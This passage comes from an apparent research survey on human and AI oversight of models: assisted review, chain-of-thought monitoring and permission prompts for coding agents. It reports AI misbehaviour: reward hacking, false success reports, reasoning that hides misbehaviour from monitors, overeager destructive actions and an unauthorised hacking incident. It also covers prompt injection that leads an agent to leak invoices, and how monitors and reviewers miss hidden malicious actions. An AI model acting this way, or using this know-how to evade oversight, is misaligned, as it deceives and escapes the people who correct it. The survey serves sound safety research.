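4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems;
5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to test its answer. They got 73% right and the other half got 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Each participant did about 16 hours of research in total, and on average they would have scored at least as well by agreeing with every answer.

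After doing their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, which helps explain the result. Recchia's team attribute this increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a reason to trust it.

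That reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose one in five wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Someone who finds nothing should raise their confidence from 75% to 79%, and someone who finds that the answer is wrong should lower it to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 63%. If it rises instead, people found too few contradictions, gave them too little weight, or counted weak support as strong.

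Their research did help somewhat, since they moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A critic that names a specific fault might help more than a list of topics to research.

The participants were not experts in the subjects they judged, and Recchia and colleagues say that expert reviewers might be less prone to the bias. Their result still sets a useful standard, that any form of assisted review should do better than simply agreeing with the model. They also cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of 106 experiments, which found that human-AI teams usually did better than either alone when the people were stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

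### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most experiments on assisted review score reviewers on whether their verdict is right, so a reviewer who rejects a flawed proof because they mistook a correct step for an error gets full marks.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by some of the same researchers, provides material for a stricter test. It presents five datasets of long, expert-level solutions. For each solution, specialists had either confirmed that it was correct or identified what was wrong.

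| Dataset | Subject | Items that experts marked as reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Questions that apply theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments about whether programs are correct | 1,266 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | 372 |

The reviewer has to say whether a solution is flawed and then name the flaw. An AI grader compares this answer with the expert's description. One part of Python650 contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors. The reviewer gets no credit for agreeing with the verdict and has to explain what is wrong with the argument.

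Reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason matters most when the verdicts are used to train a model. If a critic is rewarded whenever a reviewer rejects flawed work, a convincing but false objection earns the same reward as a true one. Training could then make the critic more persuasive without making it better at finding faults. *FindTheFlaws* tested AI models from 2024 and 2025 in the reviewer's role, and their performance varied widely. Its datasets could be used in the same way to test people working with a critic, which would directly measure whether people can tell true criticisms from false ones.

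### Mistakes that survive review

So far, people have planted the faults or models have made them by accident. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about what happens when models learn from the reviews. They consider AI systems that do research on AI safety and are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval makes mistakes rarer only if reviewers catch them.

A simple example shows how quickly this can change the mix of errors a reviewer faces. Suppose a model's work contains 90 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

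| Rounds of training | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Reviewers' hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 18% |

After two rounds, the reviewers are as good as they were at the start, and the work has improved from 100 errors to 9. For many purposes, that improvement is what matters. But reviewers would now find only about 1.6 errors, and a developer who still assumed the original hit rate would conclude that there had been 2 in total rather than 9. The example also optimistically assumes that training only removes errors. Training on approval may make a subtle error more common if the error makes results look more impressive.

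Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors in research done by AI to be hard to spot. Some will be unlike human errors. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. AI systems may also start designing the measures that other research tries to improve, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

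Many errors are still easy to catch. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time on impossible coding tasks, but a reviewer can discover these false reports by running the program.

The best reply to their argument is that reviewers will have help from AI critics. An error then has to get past both the person and an AI that may notice different things, and the critic improves along with the model it checks. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Developers can also train on results that don't depend on a reviewer's approval, such as whether a program passes its tests or a computer accepts a proof. In most fields, later work also exposes the mistakes that reviewers miss.

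Recent evidence from scientific publishing supports part of this reply. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of research papers with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that an AI model and former journal editors judged the reviews, and both preferred the AI reviews in a large majority of blind comparisons.

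Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, doubts that these judges could tell which reviews were scientifically deeper. AI judges may favour reviews that resemble their own thinking, and the editors had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. As in step 3, a person can prefer a criticism without knowing whether it is true. Other comparisons are mixed. King and Worthington cite one study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another of 40 heart-research manuscripts in which editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

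The kinds of fault that AI reviewers find are more informative than the overall ratings. Li agrees that AI reviewers are good at spotting errors. But after the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added an AI review to each of about 23,000 papers, the authors named weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness as its main faults. Nitpicking takes up human attention, because somebody has to read every point and decide whether it matters. Li describes an AI-written review with more than 30 bullet points.

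Results from mathematics hint that authors share fewer major errors when they check their work with such tools first. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics papers posted online. The search found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026 and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. The author, Tim Gehrunger, says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them.

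Fewer serious errors in published mathematics would be valuable, but the second figure amounts to only two papers, and the two groups may differ in other ways. If the search used AI models similar to those that authors use, it would tend to miss the same errors. The drop would then overstate the improvement, as the reviewers' findings do in the example above.

The reply is weakest for judgments that nobody can check. A critic trained on people's rankings may share their blind spots, and McAleese and colleagues warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. METR's latest tests suggest models are also weaker at this kind of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

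These are only two tasks, but they resemble the judgments that safety research needs, such as whether an experiment is evidence of how a more capable model will behave. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error. They propose an experiment in which one team uses an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The experiment would measure how well assisted reviewers catch errors chosen to get past them.

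## Reading a model's chain of thought

A reviewer who sees only a finished program or report has to guess how the model produced it. Many current models write out their reasoning before producing the final output, and sometimes they write explicitly that they are about to cheat. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, proposed using this written reasoning for oversight.

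They gave two reasons to expect the reasoning to be informative. The first is that models need to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token, so any long series of dependent steps has to go through the text, much as a person multiplies two large numbers on paper. The most serious harms, such as sabotage or secretly copying a model to another computer, would probably take long planning, and some of that planning should appear in the text.

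The second reason is that models often think aloud even when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". They consider this habit less dependable than the need to write things down.

Either a person or an AI monitor can read a model's chain of thought. A person doing this has to get through all of it, stay alert while nearly all of it is harmless, and understand what the model is doing. An AI monitor can read everything and pass suspicious cases to a person, who has to decide whether each one is a real problem, often quickly and from an excerpt. Korbak and colleagues had the AI monitor in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor, used inside the company, that covers all work in which the model uses tools and "pages humans who can stop workloads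 as appropriate".

### The reading time

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary prose. Reasoning full of code or mathematics would take longer.

Suppose a company's agents write a billion tokens of reasoning a day, in 100,000 traces (records of reasoning) of 10,000 tokens each. One trace takes about half an hour to read. Suppose also that ten of the traces contain real misbehaviour, and that an AI monitor has a hit rate of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. The reviewers' work then depends mostly on the monitor's false alarm rate:

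| | No monitor | Monitor with 1% false alarms | Monitor with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces for people to read | 100,000 | about 1,010 | about 110 |
| People needed, reading eight hours a day | 6,500 | 66 | 7 |
| Share of those traces with real misbehaviour | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% |

Without a monitor, the company could not have people read everything. With a monitor that had a 1% false alarm rate, it could hire enough readers to check the flags, but fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. When targets were about that rare, people searching Wolfe's baggage images missed 30% of them. Reviewers who missed the same share would confirm about six of the ten cases. They may do better than that, because a monitor can point them to the suspicious passage and they have more time than someone searching an image.

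### Working out which steps mattered

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell how one step of a model's reasoning leads to another. The study used reasoning that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, wrote for 15 grade-school mathematics problems. The problems were easy enough that readers could concentrate on the reasoning.

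To find out which steps mattered, the researchers deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the original. They turned off the model's randomness so that only the deletion could change the result. Another AI model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

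Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target. Participants also saw how the target would have changed without that earlier sentence. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and extra time on a question made no significant difference.

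Agreement between readers was not a good sign of accuracy either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These popular answers were correct 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, but 40% according to its results section. The 40% figure must be the right one, since 42% of 25 questions would be 10.5 correct answers.

The overall average also combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which is better than guessing, and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is slightly worse.

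In one of the test's questions, a model was working out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints on three days. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", though most people would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints. Without the filler, the model moved on to something else, but without the sentence about the length it still wrote much the same thing, presumably because the length was also in the original question.

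The test therefore measured whether readers could identify what led the model to write a particular sentence next, which can differ from the facts its final answer depended on. A reader could fail the test and still follow the whole solution. The result is good evidence that people can't reconstruct a model's process just by reading, but it is weak evidence about whether they understand what the text states.

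### Noticing what the text states

An overseer who reads "Let's hack" in a model's reasoning about a software test doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to it. Recognising a plainly stated intention is a different skill from the one Levy and colleagues tested, and probably an easier one. In the experiments that came closest to testing it, researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning rather than bad intentions.

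Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions of about four steps in six formats. With a plain chain of thought, participants picked out the step with the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound solutions. In the same format, they agreed only weakly on which step led most directly to the answer, so people can evidently find a mistake without agreeing on how the reasoning works.

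These percentages are rough because they come from at most 50 readings per format. The format also made a large difference. The most popular one, which 13 of the 50 participants preferred overall, presented a plan before the steps that carried it out. Participants using it located only 57% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19% of the sound solutions.

People did worse on matters of judgment. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) had 800 people each read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable.

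| Fault in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Something important left out | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Subtracting the false alarm rate leaves a signal of about 0.54 for contradictions but only 0.24 for omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault in untampered reasoning from six models. This is a problem for oversight because reasoning that leaves out the important part can look complete. Readers were less likely to report an error when the wording was confident or when they agreed with the model's verdict.

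A model's reasoning can also persuade people without helping them catch mistakes. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult entrance-exam problems. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers judged 53.8% of them correctly, and people who also saw the model's reasoning judged 60.4% correctly. But the gain came from accepting more of the right answers. The published figures imply that people caught about 47% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 45% with it. A third group, which read arguments for and against each answer, caught about 53% of the wrong answers.

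Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The participants also couldn't solve most of the problems themselves, so they are a reasonable stand-in for people overseeing an AI system that works beyond their expertise, but a poor one for expert reviewers.

### Long reasoning

Real traces are much longer than the ones in these experiments. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced users studied a reasoning trace that contained errors. Many found it too long, repetitive and badly organised to keep track of. Four said they couldn't connect conclusions to the statements supporting them when the model changed direction or corrected itself. Users also wanted to search the web or compare the text with what they already knew, which adds to the reading time.

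Chen and colleagues then built a tool that marks suspicious sentences and draws the links between steps. Sixteen people who tried it rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors. The researchers did not measure how many errors people found with or without the tool, so the ratings show only that users liked it. The results on preferred formats suggest that users' preferences may be a poor guide to how well the tool works.

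In a test on 13 traces averaging 156 sentences each, the automatic part of the tool flagged 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A user would have less to read but would have to check and dismiss most of the flags.

### Whether the reasoning reflects the computation

Even a perfect reader of a chain of thought can learn only what it contains. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, and several studies from 2026 found mismatches.

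A model can settle on an answer before its chain of thought shows it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity to estimate, at each step, whether the model had settled on the right answer, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. Across nine open models, the two matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised but the text continued as if the model were still deciding. Replacing the text of such steps with other text left accuracy almost unchanged.

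The match ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and the test, so the average is not very informative. The measure also covers only timing, so a model's later steps could still be an accurate explanation, just as a person who sees an answer at once may still write out the working honestly. But an overseer would be wrong to read those steps as the process that produced the answer, and would have spent time on text that had little effect on it.

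A model can also reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning. For *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems, which allowed a program to check every step. On the hardest problems, which went beyond those in the training data, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid traces used the wrong quantities but had the right form and correct arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have passed them.

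In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in 10% of the sentences in the training data. Models trained on this data got nearly as many answers right as before, but never produced a valid chain of reasoning. The researchers point out that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even if the chain it wrote was invalid. Their models were also tiny by current standards.

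Much stronger models make the same kind of mistake less often. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. These numbered solutions, which the models wrote on request, may be tidier than the models' private reasoning.

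Physics specialists found it hard to agree on where the false steps were, even though the steps were written out and a skilled reader could find them. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step went wrong first.

### The defenders' case

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring can accept most of these results, because an overseer doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking to catch a stated plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues present monitoring as one imperfect layer of safety among several, and warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

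They can also reply that many of the mismatches come from easy tasks, where models hardly need to write anything down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which hard enough tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. It proposes tracking legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

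Two of the 2026 results count against this reply. Li and colleagues found that the timing tended to match worst where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, and Puduppully and colleagues found that invalid reasoning became more common as problems got harder. Both studies used models well behind the leading ones, and neither involved planning anything harmful. The argument from necessity is still plausible for the dangerous cases, but nobody has tested it well on them.

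Some practical evidence also supports monitoring. After OpenAI's agents took part in an unauthorised hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls the incident arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of agents acting without permission. OpenAI was judging in hindsight, but it was judging real behaviour rather than a test.

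### How well AI monitors do now

AI monitors can read far more than people, but they are not always good at checking what they read. Yeadon and colleagues gave the physics solutions to eight AI monitors, from fairly weak models to leading ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of sound solutions that a monitor passes. Guessing would score 50%. The monitors averaged 64% when they judged the reasoning without the correct answer and 80% when they were given it.

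Having the correct answer helped them catch errors in solutions that reached a wrong answer, but there was no sign that it helped when a solution reached the right answer through a false step. Tests that supply the answer can therefore make a monitor look better at checking reasoning than it is. A plan to steal data may also be much easier to recognise than a mistake in quantum physics, so the 64% figure does not estimate how well monitors detect misbehaviour.

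Developers publish more direct tests, but these are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring depends on five conditions. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, people must be able to read the text, the text must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must add something beyond watching the model's actions. They audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026. For each condition, at least one company had reported a measure, but no company had reported on all five.

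Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported signs that their models' reasoning is getting harder to monitor. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models, but more powerful models did better on its measure of unfaithful reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the text.

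OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI's other alignment tests also showed fewer violations of safety and security restrictions, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

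### The person who receives the flag

A person on call sees only the flagged cases, not the routine requests that permission prompts produce. But they may not be able to read those cases unaided. When OpenAI published excerpts of reasoning from misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman presume that the originals were hard to follow. If an AI system writes such an interpretation, the person depends on AI both to choose the case and to explain it, and the two systems may make the same errors.

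Davies and Bearman want developers to report legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, would give the scores. The scores would show whether people could still read the reasoning, but not how often they would reach the right verdict about a flag. A developer could measure that by planting known cases of misbehaviour among the flags and counting how many the reviewers confirm.

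Developers can safely use a reviewer's verdict on a model's reasoning to stop an action or start an investigation. But Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may make the reasoning less informative. Even showing the reasoning to people who label answers could have this effect, because their opinion of the reasoning would influence which answers they prefer. Unlike preference labels, verdicts on reasoning may therefore be most valuable if developers keep them out of training.

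If misbehaviour appears in the chain of thought, the scheme loses effectiveness fairly gradually as reviewers dismiss more of the correct flags. The failure is more serious if the reasoning no longer shows the misbehaviour, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer would then see nothing wrong. Developers can look for this by comparing how much misbehaviour is caught by monitors that read the reasoning and by monitors that see only the model's actions. If the difference shrinks, either the reasoning has become less revealing or the monitoring of actions has improved, and developers would need further tests to tell which.

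## Approving an agent's actions one by one

An overseer can also stop an agent's action before it runs, whatever the agent's reasoning contained. Coding agents and many others allow this through permission prompts. When the agent proposes an action, such as running a command or sending a file, the software pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse it. If the person refuses, the agent looks for another way or asks what to do. The overseer is usually the agent's user, who also wants the job finished.

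Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples of actions worth refusing. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these actions to the model being too eager to help, so an overseer looking for signs of hostility would have found none.

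The scheme mainly requires attention. A user may get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all of them harmless. The user also needs some skill to work out what a command will do.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic sees the contrast as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

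Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let it run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which gives it much the same access. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate proves little by itself, though. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer approves 99.9% of them, and an overseer who never looks approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that approved 713 of 720 actions, or 99%, a rate that fatigue can't explain. Anthropic also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but they may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the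 figure doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous one.

Users' own accounts are more direct evidence. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful as they kept using agents. They approved familiar prompts without much thought and sometimes skipped review when a deadline was tight. Experienced users still watch their agents to some extent, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which they turned on automatic approval more often than new users but also interrupted the agent more often.

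Reviewers of AI-written code show a similar drift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which people asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews.

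Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the study did not measure code quality, and developers updated all four main agents while it ran. Better code from the agents would also have led to more approvals and fewer comments for the agents but not for human authors.

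### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

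The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action in the product's "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
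| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or a tester could have stopped a command, 89.6% would have been stopped, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this fall may come from differences between people, since testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. Even if fatigue caused the fall, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the commands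 early in the session.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to ordinary users. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and used the result to justify a change in its default settings. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose and less idea of what a normal command looked like. Anthropic gave no false alarm rates for this experiment, so it is unclear how many harmless commands each side would have stopped.

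Still, even if people caught three times as many such commands when protecting their own projects, they would catch only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that the classifier does better than people constantly approving actions. He points out that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

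Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What careful review can add

The classifier does worse on some real cases. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier raised false alarms on only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

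In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (the pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This is the best argument for keeping a person in the loop, because users know what they meant. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it was not a replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its August announcement still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

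That advice only works if people are careful when it matters, and most of the testers approved a command that was meant to be clearly dangerous. A user who has set aside time to review one change to a live database will probably review it better than someone who sees it as the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, but Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

### What the prompt leaves out

An attentive person can also approve a harmful action because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt had been uninformative in 31. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. According to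 *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough for an overseer to judge it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Malicious instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the overseer can only see the problem by knowing how the agent made the file.

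Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
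| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped more than showing the log. The adjusted difference favoured stating the consequence by 7.9 percentage points, but could plausibly have favoured the log by 3.8 points. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

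Better prompts take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the last version would take about 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the first. The volunteers also had unusually favourable conditions, because half the requests were malicious. Even with the short description, they caught 45% of the malicious requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but people usually miss more targets when targets are rare.

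### When more prompts lower safety

If attention runs out, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a guard that sends some of an agent's actions to a person and allows the rest. The chance that the person catches a dangerous action depends on how many they have already reviewed:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

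Here *ℓ* is the action's place in the day's queue and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to *C*. After that, the hit rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of which are dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. The dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. If the guard sends all 100, the reviewer's hit rate is 100% for the first 25, falls steadily over the next 40 and stays at 20% for the last 35, for an average of 56%. About 4.4 dangerous actions get through. A guard that sends only the riskier actions can do better, even if it misses a few:

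| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Reviewer's average hit rate | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 4.4 |

The middle policy wins only because the guard is good at picking which actions to review. If it chose 40 at random, they would include about four of the dangerous ones, and 6.2 dangerous actions would run. In this model, an extra review does harm only when a safe action uses up attention before a dangerous one arrives. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found in its own simulations that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

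Turan applied the model to 125 actions that he had labelled by hand, most of them chosen to be difficult. An AI model scored their risk. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for sending everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% for sending everything.

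An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When Turan's guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent 26%, the attack had no chance until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The reviewers in all of these results are simulated. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so more review was bound to become harmful at some point, and he says that only a study of real people could establish the effect. Anthropic's testers did get worse with more prompts, but their hit rate started at about 17%, whereas that of Turan's reviewers starts at 100%. If real users resemble the testers, showing them fewer prompts would raise their hit rate to about 17% at best, and improving on that would require changing the prompts themselves.

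### Fewer and larger decisions

The simplest way to reduce the number of prompts is to restrict what the agent can damage. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work freely but needs permission to reach outside files or networks. In OpenAI's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who see too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary first. Sandboxing doesn't require the overseer's attention, but someone has to set the boundary correctly, and agents can still do unwanted things inside it.

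Users can also make some decisions in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026). They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

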